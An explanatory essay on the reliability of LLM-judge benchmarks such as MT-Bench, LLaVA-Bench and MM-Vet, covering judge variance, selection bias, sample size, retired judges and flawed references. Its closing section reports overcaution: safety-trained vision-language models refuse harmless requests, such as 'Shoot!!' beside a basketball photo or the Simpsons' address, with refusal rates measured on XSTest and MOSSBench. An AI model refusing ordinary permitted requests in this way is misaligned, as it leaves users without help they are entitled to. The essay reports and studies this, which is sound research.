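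Zhu and colleagues also give each score an error bar, such as 6.09 ± 0.20 for Qwen with GPT-5.2 as judge, and label it a 95% confidence interval. These bars closely match one standard error calculated from the variance estimates, so the true 95% intervals are probably about twice as wide.

### Rotating the judges

The five judges gave Qwen average scores of 5.99, 6.09, 7.16, 8.02 and 8.39. V_judge for Qwen is 0.947, so a randomly chosen judge's score would typically be almost a full point from the panel's average. Zhu and colleagues calculate that when one randomly chosen judge scores one answer per question, the choice of judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance in the score.

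That percentage exaggerates the problem for most comparisons. A developer normally uses one judge for both models, and a judge that is equally lenient to both doesn't change the difference between their scores. But judges are not equally lenient to every model. GPT-5.2 scored 2.58 points more than Qwen when GPT-5.2 was the judge, and 0.11 points less when Qwen was the judge.

Having all five judges grade every answer would average out these differences, but it would take five times as many judge calls as using one judge. Zhu and colleagues propose CyclicJudge, which takes no more calls than a single judge. The developer shuffles the questions and assigns the judges in turn, so that each of the five grades 16 of the 80 MT-Bench conversations. Every judge then has equal weight in the final score, and the judges' average leniency or strictness relative to the panel cancels out.

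To test the method, they repeatedly drew small samples from their data and compared each sample's ranking of the five models with the ranking from the full data. Each approach in the table uses five judge calls per question.

| How the judge calls are used | Rank correlation with the full panel | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge grades everything | 0.716 | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.955 | 32.8% |
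| All five judges grade one answer | 0.969 | 27.2% |
| Judges take turns | 0.980 | 20.0% |

With ten times as many judge calls, rotating judges put a different model first in only 0.2% of samples. A single judge still did so in about half of them, because more data doesn't correct that judge's preferences.

The differences in first place are smaller than they look. The top three models' average scores were 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61, with standard errors of 0.07 to 0.09 even after averaging over ten answers and five judges. The order of the first two is close to random, and the full panel's ranking might well change with 80 new questions. Rank correlations are a fairer measure. Using more than one judge improves them a lot, but rotation is only slightly better than using all five judges or a random one.

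Rotation also can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as favouring long answers. The panel's quality still depends on each judge. Qwen supplies a fifth of the marks, but its own ranking of the five models had a correlation of only 0.30 with the panel's ranking.

The choice of judge matters on other kinds of tests too. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analyzed 141 answers from a safety benchmark, each graded by three judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. In this test and one on political opinions, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they left out the variation caused by such choices.

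Adding questions makes this problem worse, because the ordinary confidence interval narrows even though the score still depends on the judge. Messing estimates that using three judges and three versions of the prompt would cut the safety benchmark's standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much as the original would cut it by only another 5%.

### How large are the differences between LLaVA's versions?

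With some assumptions, these figures let us check the main results from Li and colleagues. Vicuna and the LLaVA versions scored between 5 and 7 on MT-Bench. Weaker models have larger standard errors, so 0.25 is a reasonable guess for each. Question difficulty accounts for about 47% of Qwen's variance when the judge is fixed. If the same questions are hard for two models, their scores should therefore have a correlation of about 0.5, which makes the standard error of the difference also 0.25.

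LLaVA-Bench requires more guesswork. Suppose the reference answers average 9 marks and the tested model's marks have a standard deviation of 2, close to the 1.8 for Qwen on MT-Bench. If the reference average is treated as fixed, the standard error of the relative score is

100 × 2 / (9 × √60) = 2.9 points

Allowing for questions that share an image raises the standard error of one model's score to about 3.5 points. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between them is also about 3.5 points. This estimate is probably not too high, since variation in the answers alone contributes about 2.8 points.

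| Comparison | Test | Change | Estimated standard error | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-13B | MT-Bench | −0.58 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| LLaVA-13B → plain fine-tuning | MT-Bench | −0.98 | 0.25 | 3.9 |
| LLaVA-13B → rejection sampling | MT-Bench | +0.23 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA-13B → DPO | MT-Bench | +0.74 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Vicuna-13B → DPO | MT-Bench | +0.16 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
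| LLaVA-13B → plain fine-tuning | LLaVA-Bench | −9.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| LLaVA-13B → DPO | LLaVA-Bench | +6.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-13B → DPO | MM-Vet | +4.9 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-7B → DPO | MM-Vet | +9.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The harm from plain fine-tuning is clear. LLaVA's loss relative to Vicuna and the improvement from DPO on MT-Bench are probably both real. But the claim that DPO made LLaVA better than Vicuna at text depends on a difference of 0.16, which is well within the noise. The apparent partial recovery from rejection sampling is also well within the noise.

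Noise may also explain why the model trained with half the preference pairs swapped still scored 0.27 higher than the original LLaVA, since the difference is only about one standard error.

None of these estimates includes variation between training runs. In experiments that Wang analyzed, the effect of retraining with a different random seed varied widely between tests. It produced significant differences more often than chance would on one question-answering test, but fewer on a test of everyday reasoning. A developer can't infer the size of this effect from the standard error and has to train the model more than once to measure it.

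### Picking the best of several results

Li and colleagues chose DPO's settings by training on 1,000 examples with each of eight combinations and comparing the resulting LLaVA-Bench scores. This is a problem because they also used LLaVA-Bench as one of the tests to compare DPO with other methods.

When a developer picks the highest of several noisy scores, that score is usually partly due to luck, and trying more settings tends to raise it. Suppose several settings are equally good, and their scores differ only through random variation with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of two scores will be 1.1 points above the true value, the best of four 2.1 points, and the best of eight 2.8 points.

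The eight scores were 59.1, 60.4, 73.1, 73.8, 74.1, 74.4, 75.3 and 77.4. The lowest two are clearly worse, and both combined a high learning rate with averaged log probabilities. The other six average 74.7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. That is less than the 2.0 that Liu and colleagues found when one LLaVA model answered the questions three times, so these six settings could be equally good.

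If the six settings are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the best of the six should score about 2.5 points above their true level by luck alone. The best score was 2.7 points above their average. The search appeared to gain 4.3 points over the original LLaVA, which scored 73.1, but the average gain across the six settings was 1.6 points.

The final DPO score of 79.1 is less affected than the 77.4. It came from a new model trained on the full data, so any luck in the earlier model's answers would not carry over. But both models answered the same 60 questions, and a setting that happened to suit those questions would keep its advantage. DPO's gains on MT-Bench and MM-Vet are better evidence than its gain on LLaVA-Bench, because those two benchmarks were not used to choose the setting.

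The comparison between methods was also uneven, because DPO had a search over eight settings while plain fine-tuning, SteerLM and rejection sampling used settings from LLaVA's original training. The number of DPO settings isn't entirely clear, because the paper's text lists β values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but its results table has only 0.1 and 0.5.

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another. For example, they could tune on LLaVA-Bench's 90 COCO questions and run the final test on its 60 In-the-Wild questions.

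Comparing many methods on many benchmarks creates a similar problem. Four training methods and six benchmarks give 24 comparisons with the original LLaVA. Even if none of the methods had any effect, 24 independent comparisons would have a 71% chance of producing at least one significant result. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, corrects for this with Holm's procedure, a standard method that sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons. The package counts every comparison, so a researcher can't weaken the correction by reporting only the best ones.

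With 24 comparisons, the largest difference would have to exceed about 3.1 standard errors to count as larger than the noise. By the estimates above, the drop in MT-Bench score from plain fine-tuning exceeds this threshold, and DPO's gain on MT-Bench falls just short of it.

### How many questions would be enough?

Before running a test, a developer can calculate how many questions it needs. The usual aim is an 80% chance of finding a significant difference when the true gain is δ. If V is the variance of the difference between the two models' marks on a question, the formula from Miller becomes

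n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ² ≈ 7.85 · V / δ²

Detecting a gain half as large therefore requires four times as many questions. The smallest gain an existing benchmark can reliably detect is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. The table uses the same assumptions as before, including a correlation of 0.5.

| Test | Current size | Smallest gain it can reliably detect | Size needed for smaller gains |
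|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 conversations | 0.7 | 160 for a gain of 0.5, 980 for 0.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 60 questions | 10 points | 230 for 5 points, 1,400 for 2 |
| MM-Vet | 218 questions | 9 points | 740 for 5 points, 4,600 for 2 |

The LLaVA-Bench figures assume that the number of images grows with the number of questions. LLaVA-Bench seems to need fewer questions than MM-Vet, but points on the two tests aren't equivalent. Models' relative scores on LLaVA-Bench are often close together, so a 5-point gain may be harder to achieve there.

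MM-Vet, with 218 questions, is too small to reliably detect a gain like the 4.9 points from DPO. If that were the true gain, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a gain of 3 points.

Writing more questions takes a lot of work, especially if each one needs an image and a careful reference answer. Collecting more answers to the existing questions is easier and can make much smaller differences detectable. In another of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions, about as many as MM-Vet. When each model answers every question ten times instead of once, the smallest detectable gain falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

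Wang found a similar improvement with real models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In an ordinary comparison of two averages, a difference must be at least about 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. For a developer to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain, the true gain must be about 40% larger than these thresholds.

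## Can scores from different judges and years be compared?

Papers on new models often copy older models' scores from earlier papers into their own results tables. Besides the tested model, a score depends on the questions, the judge version and the grading prompt. If the new paper changes any of these three, its table no longer compares only the models.

Suppose that judge J₁ graded model A a few years ago and judge J₂ now grades model B. If S(A, J₁) is the score that A got from J₁, the apparent gain has two parts:

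S(B, J₂) − S(A, J₁) = [S(B, J₂) − S(A, J₂)] + [S(A, J₂) − S(A, J₁)]

If the old judge graded model A and the new judge graded model B, the gap between their scores is the sum of two parts. The first is B's lead over A when the new judge grades both. The second is the change in A's score when the new judge replaces the old one, which has nothing to do with B. Suppose A got 6.0 from the old judge and would get 7.2 from the new one, while B gets 7.0 from the new one. B then appears to be a full point better, although the new judge rates it slightly lower than A.

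The choice of judge can change an MT-Bench score considerably. When Zhu and colleagues had five judges grade the same answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, the average scores ranged from 5.99 to 8.39. Zheng and colleagues had warned about this kind of shift in 2023. In their results GPT-4 scored 8.99, while the best model in the five-judge study, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 8.75. GPT-4 scored higher because it was judging its own answers, not because it was a better model.

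### Judges that OpenAI has withdrawn

The judging script for LLaVA-Bench specifies the gpt-4-0314 release, and MM-Vet's developers used gpt-4-0613. For MT-Bench, the original paper and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), from the same group, list the judge only as "GPT-4". That name does not identify the release, because OpenAI uses undated names as pointers to dated releases.

| Judge | Where researchers used it | Shutdown date |
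|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | Original LLaVA-Bench script | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | MM-Vet | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-5 | A 2026 version of LLaVA-Bench | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | MM-Vet's current online grader | January 14, 2027 |

The first date comes from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and the second from a company email that a developer copied into the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice*. The other two are on OpenAI's current list of upcoming shutdowns. Researchers can therefore no longer repeat the original grading for LLaVA-Bench or MM-Vet through the ordinary service. OpenAI can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but few academic groups are likely to pay for it.

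GPT-4.1, the replacement judge in the online grader that Yu and colleagues host, won't be available for long either. OpenAI gave three months' notice of its shutdown and recommends GPT-6 Luna instead. MM-Vet scores from 2024, 2026 and 2027 may well come from three different judges.

Naming the exact release of the judge model doesn't always keep the score fixed. In *Score change*, a discussion on the grader's web page, the user jh-parking reported that answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B first scored 31.1 on MM-Vet, but about 28.3 when the same saved text was graded again a few weeks later. Regrading normally moves an MM-Vet score by only a few tenths of a point. Someone replied that the copy of gpt-4-0613 on Microsoft's Azure service was the cause, and suggested using OpenAI's own copy or GPT-4 Turbo. Switching to GPT-4 Turbo would have changed the judge again.

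*MM-Vet v2* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists a third score for this model on the original MM-Vet, 34.2. It lists 39.2 for the 13B version, while Li and colleagues reported 36.3 in their study of DPO. The two groups may have collected different answers from the model, so the judge didn't necessarily cause the difference. But DPO's gain would be 2.0 points if measured from 39.2, instead of 4.9.

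### An audit of judge upgrades

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) used eight judges to test whether a better judge simply gives more accurate scores: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They added two models, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, as reference points in some experiments.

Their concern is that a changed result has several possible causes. The new judge may be more capable, but it may also have different biases, do worse on one kind of question, or write its verdicts in a format that the grading software misreads. They therefore divide reliability into four components:

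- Judgment validity is how well the verdicts match human labels.
- Bias robustness is how little they change when someone swaps the answers or pads one of them.
- Aggregation independence is how far the errors of several votes are unrelated.
- Protocol auditability is whether the records show how the software reached each verdict.

They used four data sets to assess validity. LLMBar has 419 pairs of answers designed to tempt a judge into preferring the one that doesn't follow the instruction. They took 894 pairs on broad topics from PandaLM and 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena. Judge's Verdict has 200 technical answers marked on a three-level scale.

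| Data set | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The same upgrade added more than 21 points on LLMBar and nothing on PandaLM. The drop on Judge's Verdict could be due to chance, since that set is small. Yang and colleagues also made 18 comparisons between each judge and the next size or release on the three sets of pairs. Only two showed a significant gain after correction for multiple tests, both from the 1.7B to the 4B Qwen model. None of the nine MiniMax upgrades made a reliable difference to accuracy.

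Switching the judge from one MiniMax release to another can change benchmark scores even if both releases have the same pairwise accuracy. They may make mistakes on different answers, so that one favors model A and the other favors model B. They may also differ in how strictly they score, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

The bias results make such a shift plausible. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax releases. The audit's measure of verbosity bias fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. If a developer replaces a judge that favors padding with one that is mostly unaffected by it, a model that writes long answers will score lower even though the model hasn't changed.

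More votes from one judge helped very little. If three independent votes are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 80%. Repeated votes were much closer to the second case. On LLMBar, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. A formula that assumed independence was off from the juries' actual accuracy on LLMBar by a median of 7.8 points, while one that included the correlation was off by 0.8. The paper's own example, Qwen3 1.7B, is weaker evidence. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, but independent votes from a judge that is usually wrong would have made the majority less accurate.

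The largest changes came from having two judges debate before deciding. Qwen3 4B paired with GLM-5.1 gained 24.3 points between the first round and the final verdict, reaching 89.7%. GLM-5.1 reaches 90.0% by itself, so the weaker judge may just have deferred to it. The experiment can't settle this because the software treated an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and Yang and colleagues didn't keep the raw replies or a record of which ones were unreadable.

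LLaVA-Bench has a similar weakness because its script reads scores only from the first line of the judge's reply. A newer judge that starts with an explanation would change the scores even if it agreed with GPT-4 about every answer. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting how many verdicts the software could read, how it handled the rest, and the results of an order swap and a padding test.

The audit is good evidence that changing the judge has unpredictable effects, but readers can't use it to correct an old MT-Bench score. It doesn't cover GPT-4 or any of the three benchmarks directly, and most of its data are pairwise.

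### Several tests called LLaVA-Bench

Some researchers have kept a benchmark's name but changed its whole grading procedure. In *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026) tested a method that removes internal signals associated with invented details. They report results on LLaVA-Bench, but their judge is GPT-4V, which receives the image and gives each answer one mark from 1 to 10 for accuracy and another for detail, and they don't divide these marks by a reference answer's marks.

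*Beyond Logits* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports separate marks for accuracy and detail, with GPT-5 as the judge. It tests changes to visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which reduces invented details by contrasting the model's predictions for an image with its predictions for a distorted copy. The table shows what has been reported as "LLaVA-Bench" for one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Source | Type of score | Result before the new method |
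|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 paper | Relative score | 65.4 |
| Jing and colleagues | Relative score | 63.4 |
| Ji and colleagues | Score out of about 100 | 90.03 |
| Dastmalchi and colleagues | Accuracy and detail, out of 10 | 6.79 and 6.33 |
| *Beyond Logits* | Accuracy and detail, out of 10 | 4.30 and 4.75, with VCD |

It makes sense to score accuracy separately from detail, because the original test lets a model offset invented content by writing more. But scores on the new scale can't be converted to the old one, and the two new versions don't match each other. Dastmalchi and colleagues raised LLaVA's accuracy score by 0.29 and Chen and colleagues raised theirs by 1.80, but this doesn't show that the second method works better, because the judges and starting points differ.

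It is also unclear which model "GPT-4V" refers to in a 2026 paper. According to the forum thread on shutdowns, OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-4V preview in December 2024, so the name probably refers to a later release. Dastmalchi and colleagues write that the judge compares the original model's answer with the modified one. If the judge receives both answers in one prompt, LLaVA's score of 6.79 may depend partly on the other answer.

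Researchers report MT-Bench results either as an average score or as a win rate against another model's answers. Lee and colleagues report both in their study of rewritten instructions, where the win rate sometimes rose while the average score fell. A reader who sees only that MT-Bench "improved" therefore has to check which measure improved.

### Room at the top of the scale

GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which left better models only about one point to gain. With 80 conversations, the smallest gain the test can reliably detect between models like LLaVA is about 0.7 points, so there is room for little more than one detectable gain above GPT-4's score. Strong models' scores vary somewhat less, which makes slightly smaller gains detectable, but a better model gains points only if the judge gives its answers higher scores than answers already rated excellent.

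Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench*, a catalog entry for GPT-4's published ratings of 34 chat models, lists the test as not saturated. That is reasonable for those models and for LLaVA-1.5 and its variants, which score between 5 and 7. The test's ceiling matters when ranking the strongest current models, but much less when checking whether image training damaged a small model.

MM-Vet had more room for higher scores when its developers, Yu and colleagues, last compared many models, in results published with MM-Vet v2 in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the original test, with 74.2, followed by GPT-4o with 69.3. LLaVA-Bench scores can exceed 100, but they are still limited because no mark can exceed 10. If the reference answers average 9, the highest possible relative score is 111.

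### Wrong reference answers in MT-Bench

MT-Bench's judge grades math and reasoning answers against reference answers that GPT-4 wrote. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues checked the references for all 40 questions in these two categories, counting each turn as a question. Fifteen references (37.5%) were either wrong or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning.

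*Inflection-2.5* (2024), Inflection AI's announcement of a chat model, had already reported a similar problem: nearly 25% of the examples in reasoning, math and coding had wrong reference solutions or questions with flawed premises. This figure doesn't conflict with that of Krumdick and colleagues, because the two cover different categories and count different faults. Inflection AI released a corrected version and said its model's results on that version were closer to what it expected from other benchmarks. The company had an interest in such a correction, but Krumdick and colleagues had no model to promote and found even more errors.

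They also measured how reference answers affect a judge's marking. Human experts, mainly finance professionals, marked 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect, and several judges then marked the same answers. On questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, the kappa for agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. On questions that GPT-4o got wrong, its kappa in pairwise comparison was only 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference.

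If a strong model answered all 15 of these questions correctly but lost four marks on each because of a bad reference, its overall MT-Bench score would fall by 15 × 4 / 160, or about 0.38. A weaker model that made the same mistakes as GPT-4 could gain marks instead. The reference errors can therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak models, but correcting them creates another version of MT-Bench whose scores don't match the old ones.

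### Public questions

A model may also have been trained on the questions. Zheng and colleagues released MT-Bench's questions in 2023 along with thousands of human votes, and the Stanford collection adds complete model answers and GPT-4's judgments of them. A model trained on this material could repeat a correct solution to a math problem. For the Hawaii blog post, which has no single right answer, it could learn from the examples what kinds of answers GPT-4 rates highly.

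Models could have been trained on some of MM-Vet's material before its release, because most of its images and some of its reference answers came from the internet. For example, a model's training data could have included an explanation of a meme before anyone used the meme in a test question.

Leakage of test questions into training data would usually favor newer models, because the questions had been public for longer when those models' data were collected. It can therefore look like progress over the years. The size of the effect is hard to establish because developers rarely publish their full training data. Comparing one model before and after image training is safer, since both versions share whatever the original model had memorized. This comparison fails only if the new training data contain the questions or the training makes the model forget them.

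### What the successors changed

MM-Vet v2 keeps the 218 original questions and adds 299 new ones, for a total of 517. The main addition is requests that mix text with several images, such as finding three differences between two pictures. People wrote or found all the reference answers in the first version. For the new questions with long answers, GPT-4V drafted the reference answers and experts corrected them.

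The new questions in version 2 changed some rankings considerably. Qwen-VL-Max beat InternVL2-Llama3-76B on the original MM-Vet, 66.6 to 64.4, but lost on version 2, 55.8 to 68.4. Much of the reversal comes from questions with sequences of images, on which Qwen-VL-Max scored 27.3 and InternVL2 scored 59.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score on version 2, 71.8, but GPT-4o's 71.0 is too close to rank one above the other. Yu and colleagues again used gpt-4-0613 as the judge, so the judge for version 2 is no longer available either.

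Arena-Hard, another replacement for MT-Bench, uses difficult prompts that people had sent to Chatbot Arena, according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). It compares each model's answers with saved GPT-4 answers, which stay the same even after OpenAI withdraws the model that wrote them. The judge still changes, and win rates also hit a ceiling once most models easily beat the old answers.

Arena-Hard's prompt also has the judge write its own answer before comparing the other two. In *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o picked the correct answer only 56.6% of the time with this prompt. Norman and colleagues used a simpler prompt and got 66.7% from GPT-4o on the same benchmark. The two studies may have treated inconsistent verdicts differently, but a ten-point gap for nominally the same judge is a good reason to take the prompt into account when comparing scores.

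WildVision-Bench applies the Arena-Hard idea to images. It has 500 requests from a website where people chat with two multimodal models and vote, and GPT-4o compares each answer with one from Claude 3 Sonnet. These requests are closer to ordinary use than ones benchmark developers would invent. The votes are an imperfect standard, since experts agreed with them 72.5% of the time. LLaVA-Bench (Wilder), a successor to LLaVA-Bench from LLaVA's developers, still reports the ratio of a model's score to a reference answer's score but uses GPT-4V as the judge.

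### Why researchers keep the old tests

None of the successors has replaced the originals. In an April 2026 version of their paper, Krumdick and colleagues still list MT-Bench and Arena-Hard among the benchmarks commonly used for the most capable models. Lee and colleagues used MT-Bench to compare training methods in 2026, and LLaVA-Bench is still used in research on invented details. Chen and colleagues tested the newer Qwen3-VL on other measures, but their LLaVA-Bench results cover only LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, both from 2023.

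Researchers usually keep an old test to compare their results with earlier work, and Chen and colleagues say they chose their judge and scale to follow established protocols. If the judge is new, this is a reason to reuse the questions but not to copy the old scores. Both LLaVA-Bench papers from 2026 properly use the same judge in their main comparison to grade the model with and without the new method.

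For MT-Bench, the Stanford collection contains the 34 models' answers as well as GPT-4's marks, so a researcher could estimate the effect of a new judge by having it grade the same answers. If the new judge averaged 0.8 points higher than GPT-4, subtracting 0.8 from its later scores would remove the general difference in strictness, but not a preference for particular models. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the gap between GPT-5.2 and Qwen depended heavily on which of the two was the judge, so no single correction fits both cases.

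If a judge has downloadable weights, a laboratory can keep a copy and use it for years, even after the judge is withdrawn. Qwen3 is one option, but in the audit its largest version was 22 points less accurate than GLM-5.1 on LLMBar. Scores from a judge that never changes will keep reflecting the same mistakes, so a laboratory would do well to save every model's answers and regrade them all when it switches to a better judge.

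## Does a good chat score say anything about safety?

MT-Bench, LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet were not built to test safety. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their MT-Bench paper "largely neglects safety". They expected that developers could measure honesty and harmlessness in a similar way by changing the judge's prompt, but the standard prompt includes neither criterion. None of MT-Bench's eight categories, MM-Vet's six abilities or LLaVA-Bench's three kinds of question covers harmful requests.

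Adding a harmful question to MT-Bench wouldn't help much in measuring safety without a new judge prompt. Suppose a user asked for help with a crime in one of the benchmark's 80 conversations. The judge has instructions to reward helpfulness, depth and detail, so it could give a polite refusal 1 on both turns and a thorough answer 10. A model that lost its safety training would then gain 0.11 on its overall score.

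Researchers still cite chat scores in papers on safety. Some report them as utility scores, to show how much a safety method reduced a model's ordinary helpfulness. Others treat a falling score as a sign that image training damaged a model's safety, or treat the score itself as a measure of alignment.

### Chat scores as utility scores

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so it would rank first if judged only on safety. A utility score makes this failure obvious, but it is less good at detecting smaller losses in usefulness.

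*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 requests and replies. When a request is harmful, the reply is a refusal that gives the reason. The researchers either trained a finished model on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, or mixed VLGuard into the model's usual training data.

After training with the first method, LLaVA-1.5-7B responded without refusing to 0.2% of harmful test images, down from 72.6%. On harmless requests, GPT-4V rated LLaVA's replies above its own 18.8% of the time before the training and 19.0% after. Three human evaluators compared 30 harmless cases and preferred the retrained model 55% of the time. Zong and colleagues also list MM-Vet among their tests but leave it out of their tables of helpfulness results.

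Liu, Shang and colleagues, in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, did use one of the three benchmarks. They tested VLGuard and their own method, CMRM, on the COCO set of LLaVA-Bench. CMRM requires no training. It estimates how a meaningless picture shifts the model's internal representation of a request, and reverses the shift while the model answers:

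corrected representation = h + α · (h_text − h_blank)

Here h, h_text and h_blank are the representations of the request with its real picture, with no picture, and with a meaningless picture, respectively. The constant α controls the strength of the correction.

The table shows results for the version of CMRM that calculates a separate shift for each request. The unsafe rate comes from VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need. ShareGPT4V is another multimodal model built on Vicuna.

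| Model | LLaVA-Bench (COCO) | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.2 | 61.5% |
| with VLGuard (mixed) | 87.8 | 2.0% |
| with CMRM | 77.3 | 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 89.7 | 31.8% |
| with VLGuard (mixed) | 90.4 | 1.1% |
| with CMRM | 89.6 | 0.8% |
| ShareGPT4V | 92.3 | 57.1% |
| with CMRM | 91.4 | 1.5% |

Both defences removed most of the unsafe answers, and no chat score fell by more than 2 points. This is good evidence that neither defence made the models useless. The smaller LLaVA gained 8.6 points with VLGuard, but this probably overstates its improvement, since safety examples are unlikely to have made it that much better at describing photographs. GPT-4V wrote VLGuard's replies, so GPT-4 may have given the model higher scores for writing more like GPT-4V. However, the larger LLaVA gained only 0.7 points.

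A later test of CMRM was much less favorable. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied CMRM and three similar defences to four multimodal models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. The defences lowered the average score on MM-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images, by 21% to 32%. LLaVA-Bench may have missed a real loss, but the two studies also applied CMRM differently. Zhang and colleagues corrected one layer of the network, while Liu, Shang and colleagues corrected all of them and found that correcting fewer layers made LLaVA less safe. Zhang and colleagues were also proposing a rival method.

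MM-Vet has also served as a utility score. In *MSR-Align*, Xia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on examples that include reasoning about a written safety policy before the answer. They compared the results with those from training on SPA-VL, an earlier safety data set.

| Model | MM-Vet before | MM-Vet after SPA-VL | MM-Vet after MSR-Align | Safe answers after SPA-VL | Safe answers after MSR-Align |
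|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL | 29.3 | 28.1 | 28.9 | 63.4% | 95.0% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 32.1 | 19.5 | 30.0 | 59.1% | 97.0% |
| VLM-R1 | 38.6 | 35.8 | 36.1 | 67.7% | 95.8% |

The safety figures come from MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with images. Training on SPA-VL lowered InternVL's MM-Vet score by 12.6 points, a clear sign of damage. Xia and colleagues conclude that their own data preserved the models' abilities. All three MM-Vet scores fell slightly, but each drop is smaller than the likely standard error, so the results are consistent with either no loss or a loss of a few points. For a third data set, BeaverTails-V, the MM-Vet results of two different models are identical, which looks like a copying error.

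Other researchers rely mostly on short-answer tests. *GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that masks suspicious parts of an image and strengthens the model's attention to a safety instruction. It lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on SPA-VL's test from 46.0% to 10.3%, while accuracy on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images, went from 78.5% to 79.2%. Zhu's team also used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the helpfulness of longer replies, which is useful because short-answer tests don't show whether a model has become curt.

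### Refusing harmless requests

A model can answer every question in an ordinary benchmark and still refuse many harmless requests, because the benchmark's questions don't resemble harmful ones. A question about yogurt brands doesn't look dangerous, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse a user who asks how to kill a Python process.

XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmless questions, using 250 that superficially resemble harmful ones, along with 200 that it should refuse. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard without ordinary examples, the share of harmless questions it answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. Its average score on two tests of questions about images barely changed, from 61.4 to 61.6. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples to the training data brought the share of harmless questions answered back up to 80.8%, still about 10 points below the original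 model.

MOSSBench and MMSafetyAware extend the idea to images. One example pairs a picture of people playing basketball with the text "Shoot!!". A model with safety training was asked whether the sentence was safe. It reasoned that the sentence probably referred to basketball, but refused to answer because the word could also be violent. In another example, it refused a question about the Simpsons' address on privacy grounds, although the Simpsons are cartoon characters.

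Both examples come from *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which retested several safety data sets on LLaVA-CoT, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Think-in-Safety contains reasoning written by a stronger model. The paper's method, SGSA, has the model write its own safety examples with guidance. The utility column gives the average score on five tests of questions about images.

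| Safety training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused | Utility average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 16.3% | 61.5 |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 86.7% | 60.3 |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 45.3% | 58.0 |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 61.3% | 61.1 |
| SGSA | 1.7% | 54.3% | 62.2 |

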